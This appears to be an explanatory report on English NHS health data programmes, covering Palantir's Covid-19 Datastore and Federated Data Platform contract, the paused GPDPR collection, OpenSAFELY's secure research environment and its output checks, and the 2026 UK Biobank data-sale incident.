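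NHS England was the data controller and Palantir a data processor, so Palantir could not use the data for its own purposes without permission. According to NHS England's (2022) impact assessment, Palantir had access to data that were either aggregated or de-identified. Neil Bhatia, a GP and data protection expert, told the news site openDemocracy that data derived from the Datastore were still personal and confidential.

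Palantir charged £1 for its emergency contract. It had approached the NHS before the pandemic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that Lord Prior, then chair of NHS England, met Palantir's Louis Mosley in San Francisco on 14 January 2020. Five NHS experts joined them for a demonstration of the software.

When the Datastore opened, the NHS promised to use the data "only" for Covid-19 and to destroy or return them after the emergency. *Personal data in a pandemic* points out that nobody had defined when the emergency would end. In December 2020 NHS England gave Palantir a two-year contract worth £23 million. Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020) explains that NHS England used G-Cloud, a government purchasing framework that does not require a published tender. By then NHS staff had been using Palantir's Foundry software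 for about nine months, which presumably gave the company an advantage over any rival.

openDemocracy sued in February 2021 with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit law firm. It argued that the new contract reached "far beyond Covid", to Brexit and general business planning, Computer Weekly reported. Dyer (2021), in *Government faces legal action over £23m deal involving patient data*, adds the claim that NHS England had not completed the required data protection impact assessment before awarding the contract.

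In March the government promised not to extend Palantir's contract beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public. It also agreed to ask the public whether such companies should have a long-term role in the NHS, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *openDemocracy sues UK govt. over secretive £23m NHS data deal with Palantir*. openDemocracy called this a legal victory, but the promise covered only future work and did not settle whether NHS England should have assessed the risks first. Palantir won the main contract for the Federated Data Platform in 2023.

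The campaigners had obtained more than the regulator. Open Rights Group's *Data Privacy and the Information Commissioner's Office During a Crisis* (2023) criticises the ICO as "noticeably absent" from discussions about the Datastore. The group campaigns for digital privacy, so it is not a neutral judge of the ICO.

### One collection for many purposes

On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital announced a permanent collection of GP records, General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR), which would replace about 300 separate collections. The General Practice Extraction Service (GPES) normally extracted specific data for a single purpose, whereas GPDPR would collect data once for many uses. Health Data Research UK, the national institute for health data science, welcomed the prospect of a dataset covering everyone in England.

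The scheme had been in preparation since care.data closed. medConfidential's *GPDPR's evolution in their own words* (2022) quotes board minutes the group obtained through freedom of information requests. The new programme's board first met in October 2016, in the old board's usual monthly slot, and approved the previous meeting's minutes. In early 2018 the BMA was refusing to discuss the dataset because NHS Digital was still passing patients' non-clinical details to the Home Office for immigration enforcement, a practice Partridge had documented in 2014.

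In January 2020 the National Data Guardian's representatives and Understanding Patient Data, an initiative to improve public discussion of health records, advised the board to inform GPs first, then patients, and only then collect data. In March the programme agreed to postpone its work with practices until the pandemic response was over. But in September NHSX, the government's NHS technology unit, told the programme to proceed and finish by the end of the financial year. To save time, the board dropped a planned pilot in a limited number of practices.

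Practices would have supplied coded diagnoses, symptoms, test results, medicines, referrals and appointments, along with each patient's sex, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The data would have covered physical, mental and sexual health, including domestic violence and sexually transmitted infections. The collection excluded names, addresses, free text, letters, images and codes restricted by law, such as some of those for IVF. It also excluded prescriptions, referrals and appointments more than ten years old.

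Before a record left the practice, software would replace the NHS number, date of birth, full postcode and local patient number with codes. These "transit pseudonyms" would act as an encrypted wrapper around each identifier, according to NHS England's *Retire GP Data for Planning and Research Standard* (2025). This was safer than care.data's design, in which the identifiers would have left the practice uncoded.

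NHS Digital could still reverse the codes, for example to identify a patient who had agreed to join a clinical trial. It explained this in a privacy notice for practices, of which *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (2024) is a later copy. In the same notice, NHS Digital assured patients that "no one will be able to directly identify you in the data". This was true of the coded file, but it was a poor description of what NHS Digital could do by reversing the codes.

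### Six weeks and two opt-outs

NHS Digital planned to start collecting data on 1 July and gave patients six weeks, until 23 June, to return a Type 1 opt-out form to their practice. Patients who opted out after collection began could stop further collection, but NHS Digital would keep the data it already had.

Patients also had to choose the right opt-out. Only the Type 1 form would have kept their GP records out of the scheme, because the national data opt-out, though easier to set, does not apply to section 259 collections. According to the privacy notice, the NHS might later abolish the Type 1 opt-out.

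A Type 1 opt-out could also block data sharing that a patient still wanted. UK Biobank, a long-term study of half a million volunteers, warned participants that a Type 1 opt-out would keep their GP data out of the study, even though they had agreed to share it. Their consent to the study overrode only the national data opt-out.

*NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports about 1.3 million new national opt-outs in June 2021. NHS Digital would still have collected these people's GP records unless they also returned a Type 1 form.

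### The delays and the pause

medConfidential had learned of the scheme in late March 2021, days before an earlier planned launch, and says that its objections caused the first, unannounced delay. After the May launch it published *Collecting GP data* (2021), a line-by-line reply to NHS Digital's advice for the public. It complained that nobody had written to patients, that users could still receive copies of the data, and that NHS Digital had not published its impact assessment. Foxglove threatened legal action.

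The BMA and the RCGP supported sharing data for research but thought NHS Digital had rushed the final stages. They objected in a briefing for MPs (BMA and RCGP, 2021) that NHS Digital had publicised the scheme only online, leaving practices to explain it while their workload was extreme. On 4 June the RCGP asked the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, for an immediate delay. The new National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, also called for more dialogue.

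On 8 June the health minister Jo Churchill moved the start to 1 September. She insisted that the programme would still go ahead that year (AOL, *Launch of new GP data sharing system delayed amid privacy concerns*). On 24 June Hancock told MPs that researchers would use the data only inside a secure data environment.

This did not satisfy the BMA and RCGP. In a letter of 2 July, *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (2021), they asked for a public campaign, a simple online switch for both opt-outs, deletion of data after a late opt-out, and no collection until the secure environment was working. *GP data scheme may face further delay as practices refuse to hand over data* (Armstrong, 2021) reported that a group of GPs would not comply without concessions. Local committees representing 113 practices signed their open letter. Meanwhile, NHS Digital had quietly withdrawn the legal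 notice that required practices to supply the data. On 19 July Churchill abandoned the September date and set no new one.

### What NHS Digital said in its defence

In a briefing on 27 May, NHS Digital had rejected the comparison with care.data. It called GPDPR a new system, designed over three years, and pointed out that GPs already shared data for planning and research. It said a single collection would save GPs work and subject every application to the same checks. An independent group and a panel from the BMA and the RCGP would review requests for patient-level data. NHS Digital would refuse requests for insurance, marketing or other purely commercial purposes, and would charge only enough to cover its costs.

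NHS Digital also gave reasons for the most disputed parts of the design. It wanted codes for domestic violence so that planners would know where victims need support. It preferred an opt-out to an opt-in because research findings could be misleading if some groups were missing.

Much of this was fair. The controls on access were stronger than in 2013, and NHS Digital had been publishing its releases for years. *General Practice Data for Planning and Research* (Freeguard and Shepley, 2023) summarises a 2022 discussion in which participants recalled scaremongering and some false headlines about the scheme. The board minutes make it harder to accept the claim that the scheme did not evolve from care.data. In April 2019 one participant advised the board not to "overplay any differences with care.data".

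The defence also focused on what would happen after collection, whereas the doctors' main complaint was that patients did not know about the collection. *Proactive Q&A for stakeholders* (2022) shows how little publicity NHS Digital had planned. Practices would receive materials for their waiting areas as patients began to return. Freeguard and Shepley's participants thought officials had assumed that the pandemic had permanently changed attitudes to data sharing. The pandemic dataset gave officials some reason to think so, but its purpose was narrow and urgent, and the doctors had requested it.

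### Old errors and new ones

| Issue | care.data | 2021 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Informing patients | Unaddressed leaflet to homes | No leaflet or letter; online publicity and materials for practices |
| Role of GPs | Eight weeks to inform patients, without extra money or staff | Six weeks until the opt-out deadline, during the vaccination programme |
| Late opt-outs | No deletion under the original design | No deletion under the original design |
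| Access | Copies released to approved users | Copies still allowed, with growing use of a secure environment |
| Pilot | Planned only after the national launch had failed | Planned, then dropped |
| Identifiers | Uncoded when they left the practice | Coded before they left |
| Sensitive information | Sexually transmitted infections and abuse excluded | Both included |
| Impact assessment | Published around the time of the leaflet | Not published at launch |

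The first five rows list errors that NHS Digital could have avoided by reading the history of care.data. In 2014, Partridge had told NHS Digital's predecessor to find a way for researchers to work without taking copies of the data. The failure of the leaflet was even better documented, yet NHS Digital responded by sending nothing to patients' homes. One of Freeguard and Shepley's participants called writing to patients "the only thing that's ever worked".

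The lack of a published impact assessment was a new problem. By 2021 the law required an assessment, and NHS Digital said it had carried one out and would publish it after a final review, but patients and GPs had to judge the scheme without it. The range of sensitive codes and the timing were also new concerns. One participant thought that launching during a pandemic made it look as if the government was trying to "sneak something out". People also confused the scheme's name, GPDPR, with GDPR.

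### The conditions for restarting

Churchill (2021), in *GP Data for Planning and Research*, her July letter to GPs, set four conditions for starting the collection. None has led to a restart, and they stand as follows in 2026:

1. **Clear the backlog of opt-outs.** Practices had largely done this by early September 2021, according to medConfidential's *GP Data (for Planning and Research), 2021*.
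2. **Delete a patient's data if she opts out after the upload.** This has not had a practical test, because the collection never began. In June 2024 the programme still listed it as a condition to meet.
3. **Build a secure environment and make it the only route to the data, except where patients consent.** At the end of 2021 medConfidential (2021) judged that NHS Digital's environment was not ready for all GP data. The government has since pursued the same aim by another route. Under a later direction quoted by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, approved users may query records inside the GP software suppliers' systems and receive only anonymous totals. This is a separate service, and it does not create the national copy that GPDPR was meant to provide.
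4. **Make patients aware of the scheme through a campaign.** The programme published a report on its "listening phase", but in 2024 the public information campaign was still a future stage.

Churchill also promised that no data would be uploaded until the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian were satisfied. NHS Digital's *About the GPDPR programme*, last edited in June 2024, lists their approval as the first condition and no longer includes the backlog among the conditions. They have had no final scheme to approve, because NHS Digital took down the original legal documents and said it would write new ones.

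The programme's budget was also cut by 75% within a single year, which left it unable to meet ministers' commitments, according to a report listed in *All General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) articles*, an index kept by the health managers' trade journal HSJ. On 30 October 2025 NHS England retired the technical standard that specified how software suppliers should produce the data. Yet on NHS Digital's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)* page, last edited in February 2026, the NHS still says it is "developing" the collection and gives no start date.

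## Research inside secure data environments, 2020 to 2026

OpenSAFELY, a secure data environment for GP records in England, leaves the records where they are and runs researchers' analyses there, whereas both national GP schemes would have copied them into a central database. The Bennett Institute, a data science group at the University of Oxford, built OpenSAFELY in 2020 with academic and industry partners to study Covid-19. Unlike many secure environments, it does not let researchers look at individual patients' records, even with the names removed.

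OpenSAFELY covers practices that use software from TPP or Optum (formerly EMIS), the two largest suppliers, and it can link their records to hospital admissions and deaths. By early 2025 it was supporting 181 projects from 30 organisations, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025).

### One study from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to know which of two heart failure drugs keeps more patients out of hospital. It applies to NHS England with a study protocol and approval from a research ethics committee. According to NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services*, every study must fit OpenSAFELY's permitted purposes and require only data that the system holds. *OpenSAFELY data extraction*, guidance from a local medical committee representing GPs, states that NHS England must also consult the British Medical Association, the Royal College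 of General Practitioners and its own Advisory Group for Data about studies outside Covid-19.

The team then writes its analysis without any patient data. It uses a language called ehrQL to describe the dataset it wants, such as adults with a heart failure code, the drug each one takes and the date of any later hospital admission. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data, random invented records in the same format, and the researchers use these to test their code on their own computers. The Bennett Institute (2025) calls this a critical feature for privacy, because nobody has to open a real record to find a mistake in the code.

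When the code works, the team uploads it to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and submits it to run. OpenSAFELY runs it automatically inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, where the GP records are already stored. The code selects the heart failure patients from the pseudonymised records, links them to their hospital admissions and compares the two drugs. The linked dataset stays in the supplier's system, and the researchers never open it.

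Researchers using OpenSAFELY see only the tables and graphs from their analyses, in a secure viewing area called Airlock. To use a table in a paper, they must first hide any small numbers, explain what the table shows and ask for its release. Two trained checkers then review the file, and both must approve it. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* documentation, NHS England must also agree before the team shares results beyond its close collaborators.

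OpenSAFELY's public website records every run of researchers' code, including who requested it, what it did and when. Researchers can keep their code private while developing it but must publish it once they share any results. OpenSAFELY contrasts this with environments that publish only a list of approved projects. Outsiders can use such a list to see what researchers had permission to do, but they need the log and the code to check what the researchers did, and few patients could do that without expert help.

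### The Five Safes and the Goldacre review

OpenSAFELY's designers worked from the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of a model the Office for National Statistics published in 2003. It calls for safe projects, people, data, settings and outputs. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) notes that secure environments across the UK have adopted it. But the framework sets out principles without a fixed minimum for any of the five, so two organisations can both follow it and offer very different protection.

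Ben Goldacre, who co-wrote the 2016 BMJ article on care.data, argued in his 2022 review for the government, *Better, Broader, Safer*, that removing names does too little to protect detailed records. He added that once copies leave the NHS, nobody can reliably see what the recipients do with them. He recommended that the NHS concentrate on a small number of secure environments. Goldacre had a stake in this recommendation because the Bennett Institute, which he leads, had built such an environment, but Partridge had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 without any such interest. Goldacre also wanted analysts to share their code so that each team would not have to clean and prepare the same data from scratch.

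### How a table can identify a patient

Even a table of totals can reveal one person's diagnosis. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives the example of a study that publishes two tables on heart disease, one for all patients and one for men. For the youngest age group, neither shows a count below 7, but a reader can subtract one from the other:

| Patients aged 21 to 30 | With heart disease | Total in the study |
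|---|---|---|
| All patients | 8 | 20 |
| Men | 7 | 19 |
| Women, by subtraction | 1 | 1 |

The study included one woman in her twenties, and she has heart disease. Anyone who knows she was among the patients now knows her diagnosis.

Hiding a small number may not be enough. In another of OpenSAFELY's examples, a table hides the count for the youngest age group. It shows counts of 10, 15 and 25 for the other three groups and a total of 51, so the hidden count must be 1.

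OpenSAFELY therefore requires researchers to hide every count of 7 or fewer and recalculate the totals, and asks them to round the remaining counts to the nearest 5. In the example above, the table for all patients would show 10 people with heart disease out of 20, while the table for men would show a hidden number out of 20, so a reader could no longer tell how many women took part.

The protection is incomplete. The published 10 stands for a number between 8 and 12, and the hidden number is at most 7, so at least one woman must have heart disease. A reader who already knew that the study had only one woman in her twenties could still work out her diagnosis from the rounded tables. A checker who spotted this could ask the team to merge two age groups.

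OpenSAFELY used to hide counts of 5 or fewer. It raised the threshold because a published 5 could only be a rounded 6 or 7, which gave smaller counts less protection than larger ones. Safe Researcher Training's *Statistical disclosure control* (2025), a course for users of secure environments, states that there is "no theoretical solution" to the subtraction problem and suggests higher thresholds. Large counts can also reveal diagnoses if a table shows that every patient in a group has the condition.

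These difficulties explain why OpenSAFELY relies on people as well as fixed rules. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) acknowledges that using judgement takes longer and requires trained staff, but says it lets researchers release more useful results. Checkers must pass an exam. Most checks take under 30 minutes, and researchers have received most decisions within a week, according to the institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

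### Support from doctors, campaigners and juries

The BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential, which had opposed the 2021 GP data scheme, all endorsed OpenSAFELY's approach to privacy, including in letters to the Health Secretary. The BMA's GP committee explained its reasons in Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*: "There is a level of transparency with OpenSAFELY not seen elsewhere".

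Most of the evidence on public views comes from three citizens' juries held in 2021. Each had about 18 members, who spent eight days online hearing evidence about OpenSAFELY, the Covid-19 Datastore and an expansion of the Summary Care Record, a short extract from GP notes for staff treating a patient elsewhere. Most jurors supported all three programmes, but they supported OpenSAFELY most strongly and considered it the most transparent and secure. In *The power and promise of transparency*, Laverty (2024) observes that earlier research on public attitudes had found remarkably consistent concerns about transparency, consent and security. The juries show what people may think after hearing days of evidence, but few patients will ever hear that much.

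In June 2025 the Health Secretary, Wes Streeting, issued directions to extend OpenSAFELY beyond Covid-19, and practices received a legal notice giving them six weeks to comply. Two GPs commenting on Pulse's report said practices could hardly be the data controllers if they had no say over who used the records. A third asked how independent the approval of studies would be once the Department of Health and Social Care had absorbed NHS England. According to the BMA's committee, practices kept some control because nobody could query a practice's records until it had signalled its approval. However, a practice that withheld approval would be breaking the law.

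Gray (2025) told NHS England's board in *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* that the wider OpenSAFELY service would be a pilot until 31 March 2027. The service can support research, clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance for any condition. Planning and public health projects need specific agreement from the health department, NHS England and the joint GP IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP. The first applications opened in February 2026.

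### Opt-outs, cost and speed

NHS England excludes patients with a Type 1 opt-out from OpenSAFELY but includes those with a national data opt-out, unless it agrees an exception for a particular project after consulting the BMA and the RCGP. If a woman with heart failure had opted out through the NHS App, the drug study would therefore still use her record, though she might well have expected it not to. Including her record is consistent with the national opt-out policy because OpenSAFELY works under a legal direction and gives researchers only anonymous results.

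The Type 1 opt-out also has an exception. The directions reproduced by Pulse allow a public health project to include patients who have opted out if the health department, NHS England and the joint GP committee agree. NHS England states without qualification in its guidance that these patients "will not have their data processed". medConfidential supports OpenSAFELY but argues for the simpler rule of not using the data of anyone who objects.

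NHS England now charges researchers £25,000 per project for access, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). The fee could deter small teams without a grant. It may not reflect the full cost of the service, since TPP and Optum have provided some of their work free.

OpenSAFELY's restrictions also slow researchers down and limit their flexibility. Researchers cannot browse real records to investigate an odd result, and random dummy data will not reproduce every quirk in how GPs enter codes. The Bennett Institute sees an advantage in these limits, because they discourage researchers from changing a study partway through in ways that could bias the findings. Repeating a study can be particularly awkward, because if a team adds one diagnosis code, the difference between the old and new results might single out a few patients who have that code. OpenSAFELY warns that the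 team may have to wait until enough patients have moved between practices to hide the difference.

### Checking an AI model

Secure environments were designed to release statistics, which suits small statistical models. A formula for predicting hospital readmission might have 20 coefficients, each estimated from thousands of patients, and OpenSAFELY generally regards such coefficients as safe. A large neural network may have billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether they encode part of a patient's record.

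In a UK Biobank report (2026), an oversight committee warns of a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records to reproduce them. Safe Researcher Training describes checking AI models as a developing area and tells researchers that some models are too risky to release. It advises them to state in their application what they will build and where it will go, to limit overfitting (when a model memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns), and to give checkers enough information to test the finished model. These tests can find a leak but cannot prove that a large model has none.

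medConfidential's proposal to keep the model inside and release only the findings avoids this problem when researchers want to learn something, such as which patients benefit from a drug. It helps less when a hospital wants to run the model on new patients, because either the model has to leave the environment or the hospital has to send records into it. The campaigners also complain that the developers of Foresight, a model trained on national NHS records, publicised its success although no output had gone through the required check. OpenSAFELY's directions take a stricter line by allowing only aggregate, anonymous results to leave, which would seem to exclude any model that might contain patient records.

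### The UK Biobank data for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank, the study of half a million volunteers, that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer volunteers' records. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs on 23 April that at least one dataset seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data did not include names, addresses or contact details. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

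UK Biobank believes that the sellers took the data from its secure platform rather than from downloaded copies. Researchers had been able to download volunteers' records since 2012. UK Biobank opened this cloud platform in 2021. In 2024, it required nearly all new projects to use the platform and blocked downloads of the original data files. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether a results file contained individual records. According to the committee, the sellers modified volunteers' records and then exported them.

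Two of the people responsible were not registered to use the data. A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital used a colleague's login, and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital used a registered researcher's account. The third case was still unexplained in June. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset the seller supplied matched another project in Shanghai.

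UK Biobank had also adopted the Five Safes, but applied them very differently:

| Safeguard | OpenSAFELY | UK Biobank before the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | NHS England approves each study | UK Biobank approved health research in the public interest |
| People | Trained, approved users | Vetted researchers, though outsiders used their accounts |
| Data | Pseudonymised; researchers cannot view individual records | De-identified; researchers worked with individual records |
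| Setting | Records stay in GP suppliers' systems | Downloads under contract, then mainly a cloud platform |
| Outputs | Two people check every file before release | Staff reviewed publications, not exported files |

This type of theft would have been much harder in OpenSAFELY. An intruder with a borrowed login could have seen dummy data and summary tables, but not patients' records. Any code they ran would have appeared in the public log, and two people would have examined the file before it left the platform.

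UK Biobank could not simply copy this system because it has far more users and many kinds of data. It emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform, and estimates that checking their outputs by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Researchers who analyse medical images had already objected to working only on the platform because it lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank plans to introduce automated checks, partly based on AI, in early 2027.

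The older downloads are still a risk. About 1,500 institutions could download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their agreements ended. Some researchers have also accidentally published volunteers' data along with their code. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter, with one volunteer's cooperation, found their hospital diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

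UK Biobank says it knows of no case of anyone identifying a participant without the participant's help. That is limited reassurance, because its own monitoring missed the listings on Xianyu. An independent expert advising the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off.

One precaution worked. In 2025, UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed not to make GP data available through the platform until the platform had output checks, so the planned supply of GP data had not begun when the listings appeared.

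The government asked UK Biobank to suspend access on 23 April. In *A message to our participants*, the charity initially proposed limiting the size of exported files and monitoring them daily. It told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, but the platform was still closed in June, and the committee said it would not reopen without output checks. Researchers lost analyses that were running when the platform closed, and some reported missing thesis deadlines.

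Few volunteers left the study. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed their withdrawal. The *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026), Understanding Patient Data's survey of 1,279 adults that month, also found little effect on the wider public. Among the 31% who remembered news about UK Biobank, 29% said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out of sharing their data, and 32% said it did not. The volunteers who complained most had learned of the incident from the news, because UK Biobank did not finish sending its emails and letters until 7 May.

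The chief executive, Collins (2026), apologised "unreservedly" and accepted all of the committee's recommendations. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* called the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The committee had outside members, but its chair also led UK Biobank's audit and risk committee. Its secretary was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives it interviewed. The committee acknowledged that it had relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had few ways to verify them. The National Data Guardian said she was "profoundly concerned" and that people who share their data rightly expect accountability when things go wrong.

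### The Health Data Research Service

The government is setting up a Health Data Research Service to give approved researchers a simpler route to health records. The British Heart Foundation welcomed the plan in *National data service 'will simplify access for researchers'* because researchers can face obstacles and delays, and cannot get all the data they need at national level. The charity expected the service to begin towards the end of 2026.

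In January the UK Government (2026) named Melanie Ivarsson as the service's chief executive and said that it and Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, would provide up to £600 million. It also appointed Baroness Blackwood as chair and approved the service as a government company. NHS England can require hospitals and GPs to supply records under section 259, but the company cannot unless Parliament gives it further powers. It will presumably depend on NHS England and other data controllers for access, and on their existing procedures for approving studies.

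medConfidential's *HDRS could be good* (2026) gives the plan a cautious welcome, provided that research is "consensual, safe, and transparent". The group later pointed out that the service has funding for only five years. The standards that it will have to enforce were also unsettled. Murray had promised new guidance on controlling research data in April, but in June UK Biobank's committee was still waiting for the health department's guidelines on what a secure data environment must do.

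## The Federated Data Platform: design and contract, 2022 to 2025

NHS England bought the Federated Data Platform (FDP) from a consortium led by Palantir for running hospitals and planning services. The FDP is separate from the secure data environments, which serve researchers. It replaced the Covid-19 Datastore, which also used Palantir's Foundry software. A minister told the Health and Social Care Committee that the platform was live in 139 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, by June 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

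The FDP sits on top of existing computer systems and shows their information together. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Powell, 2026), gives the example of scheduling an operation, when staff may otherwise have to open several systems to find out what the patient needs and which operating theatre is free. The platform does not replace the patient's medical record.

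### How data move through the platform

Suppose the woman with heart failure needs a valve operation. Her hospital trust has its own version of the platform, called an instance or tenant. The instance combines the waiting list with test results, theatre schedules and bed numbers, so a manager can see that she is ready for surgery and offer her a cancelled slot. The trust is the data controller of its instance and decides who can use it, and Palantir is the trust's data processor.

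Her integrated care board, the regional body that plans and pays for local services, is the controller of its own separate instance. Its analysts might use it to find neighbourhoods where people with heart disease get too little care. NHS England controls the national instance and uses it for national planning.

NHS England collects and prepares data in the National Data Integration Tenant before they enter the national instance. The tenant replaced several older collection systems, according to *NHS*, a written answer to an MP by the health minister Preet Kaur Gill (2026). The data can still identify patients when they arrive in the tenant, which is why contractors' access to it caused a dispute in 2026. Separate software, called the privacy-enhancing technology, replaces the identifiers with codes, and only the coded data go on to the national instance.

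NHS England's *Form of Annex* (2025) sets out who handles data in the integration tenant. It lists Palantir as the processor for the platform and the health data company IQVIA as the processor for the privacy technology. Amazon hosts the system and Microsoft provides related services. NHS England bought the privacy technology separately to strengthen its control over the data, and it could end Palantir's contract if Palantir took control of the privacy technology's supplier.

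Hospitals often record the same fact in different ways. Even dates come in several formats, and someone has to reconcile these differences before staff can compare two waiting lists. The canonical data model is the NHS's standard set of names and formats. Foundry also has what Palantir calls an ontology, a map of things and the relationships between them, such as which patient is in which bed. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the Health and Social Care Committee that such a map was not unique intellectual property and that medicine had its own agreed standards. But he thought the daily routines that staff build around the map could be hard to separate from it.

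### In what sense it is federated

NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023), the prospectus for bidders, defines a federated platform as one in which every trust and region has its own platform that can connect with the others. This describes legal control accurately. A trust in Leeds cannot open the records of a trust in Kent, and NHS England is not the controller of either trust's instance.

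In most other respects the system is centralised. One company supplies every instance, and all instances use the same software and data model. NHS England negotiated the contract and is the only NHS body that signed it. The prospectus also called for a single catalogue to control access to data across the platform, down to individual records.

Federation in the FDP means copying records into many local instances, whereas OpenSAFELY leaves records where they are. The prospectus required the platform to store data as well as connect them. Powell is right that the FDP does not copy everything into one national database, but de-identified data do flow from the local instances to the centre for agreed planning purposes.

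Trusts also now have less freedom to stay out of the platform. In 2023 NHS England told bidders that it was not making the platform compulsory. Under its October 2025 planning framework, all hospital, community and mental health providers should be using the platform's core products by 2028–29. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data and analytics, told the committee that this was not a mandate and that NHS England had since made clear that trusts with better tools could keep them. But he confirmed that the original wording was "should" rather than "could", and trust managers could reasonably have read it as an instruction.

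### The award

NHS England invited bids on 10 January 2023 and received seven. It used competitive dialogue, a procedure in which the buyer discusses possible solutions with shortlisted companies before they submit final offers. Quality counted for 60% of the score, price for 30% and social value for 10%, according to NHS England's award notice, *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2023). Palantir signed the contract on 22 November 2023. Its partners were the consultancies Accenture, PwC and Carnall Farrar, and NECS, an NHS support organisation. Bhayat said the process took more than 15 months from business case to award.

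In June 2023, five months before Palantir signed the main contract, NHS England gave the company a £24.9 million contract to spend a year moving the most important pandemic products to whichever supplier won (NHS England, 2023). Palantir won, so the products moved from one Palantir system to another. A rival would have had to make them work on different software, which presumably made its bid riskier.

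The headline price of £330 million is a forecast for seven years, and NHS England pays for the platform according to how much it uses. The award notice lists the contract's value as £182.2 million and does not describe either sum as committed. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) reported that the £182.2 million appeared to cover the first three years, with at least £25.6 million expected in the first year. The money is for up to 240 trusts and regional bodies.

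GP records are outside the contract, as the MP Ben Coleman pointed out to the committee in June 2026. He was responding to reports that the chair of four London hospital trusts had lobbied to add them. The platform can therefore show how long a patient has waited for an operation, but not what her GP has prescribed. The exclusion seems to reflect what NHS England has bought so far rather than a permanent ban, because the contract allows NHS England to offer the platform to any provider of NHS-funded care.

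### What Palantir may do with the data

Clause 16 of NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) allows Palantir to use NHS data only to provide the service. The company may not analyse the data for itself or base any product on what it learns from them. NHS England's *Contract explainer* gives training an AI model as an example of what this forbids. Palantir may, however, collect statistics on how NHS staff use the software.

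Despite the ban, the confidentiality clause lets each side use general techniques, ideas and know-how gained under the contract in its normal business, as long as it discloses nothing confidential. Palantir could not train a model on the woman's waiting time, but its engineers could use what they had learned about how hospitals schedule surgery in their work for another customer. Shadbolt told the committee that the supplier would have gained a great deal of this knowledge, and that the NHS should do more to capture its value for the taxpayers who had paid for it.

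The public could not read most of these protections at first. NHS England published a 586-page version of the contract on 22 December 2023, but Digital Health found that most of the section on protecting personal data was blacked out. NHS England (2024) republished the contract in four parts in March 2024, and the personal data clauses are now readable.

Other parts of the contract are still secret. *Schedule 4.1 (Supplier Solution)* should describe the system Palantir agreed to provide, but it contains only a heading and a note that NHS England has withheld the text for commercial reasons. Pricing stays confidential for five years after the contract ends, so if it runs for its full seven years, outsiders cannot compare Palantir's prices with a rival's until 2036.

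### Why "break clause" is a loose name

The contract has an initial term of three years from the day the platform went live. NHS England dates the launch to March 2024, so the term ends in March 2027. NHS England can then extend the contract by two years, and then twice by one year, which would take it to March 2031.

Under clause 4.1, the contract ends in March 2027 unless NHS England gives Palantir at least 90 days' notice that it wants an extension. Politicians and journalists usually call this date a break clause, but a true break clause allows one side to leave a contract before its agreed term is over, and the contract continues if nobody uses it.

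The published clause requires notice only for an extension, although Palantir would need to know in good time if the contract were ending. Even the officials in charge have described this the wrong way round. In June 2026 Gill agreed with Coleman that the contract would end unless the government chose to extend it, but a few minutes later Bhayat told him, "We have to provide notice by December if we are not extending it."

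The deadline for giving notice is not certain. Ministers and officials have used a date in December 2026, ninety days before the end of a term that finishes in March 2027. But the contract notice of March 2024 gives the end date as 15 February 2027, which would make 17 November 2026 the last day for notice. The published definition of the term, three years from going live, supports NHS England's later date.

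If the contract expires at the end of its term, NHS England owes Palantir only any unpaid bills and payments for assets that change hands. Under clause 33, NHS England can also leave at any earlier time without giving a reason, but it must then make a termination payment. This right, which the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) confirmed to MPs, is the nearest thing in the contract to a real break clause.

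### What the NHS would keep and lose

Letting the contract expire would be simple in law. Whether it would be practical depends on what the NHS would still have afterwards.

| Item | Owner | If the NHS left |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | NHS | The NHS keeps them; Palantir must return or destroy its copies |
| Canonical data model | NHS | The NHS keeps it and can give it to a new supplier |
| Products built by NHS staff | NHS | The NHS keeps them, but would have to rebuild any parts that depend on Foundry |
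| Software written by Palantir for the NHS | Palantir | The NHS has a free, permanent licence to use and change it |
| Foundry | Palantir | The NHS loses it at the end of the contract and any handover period |

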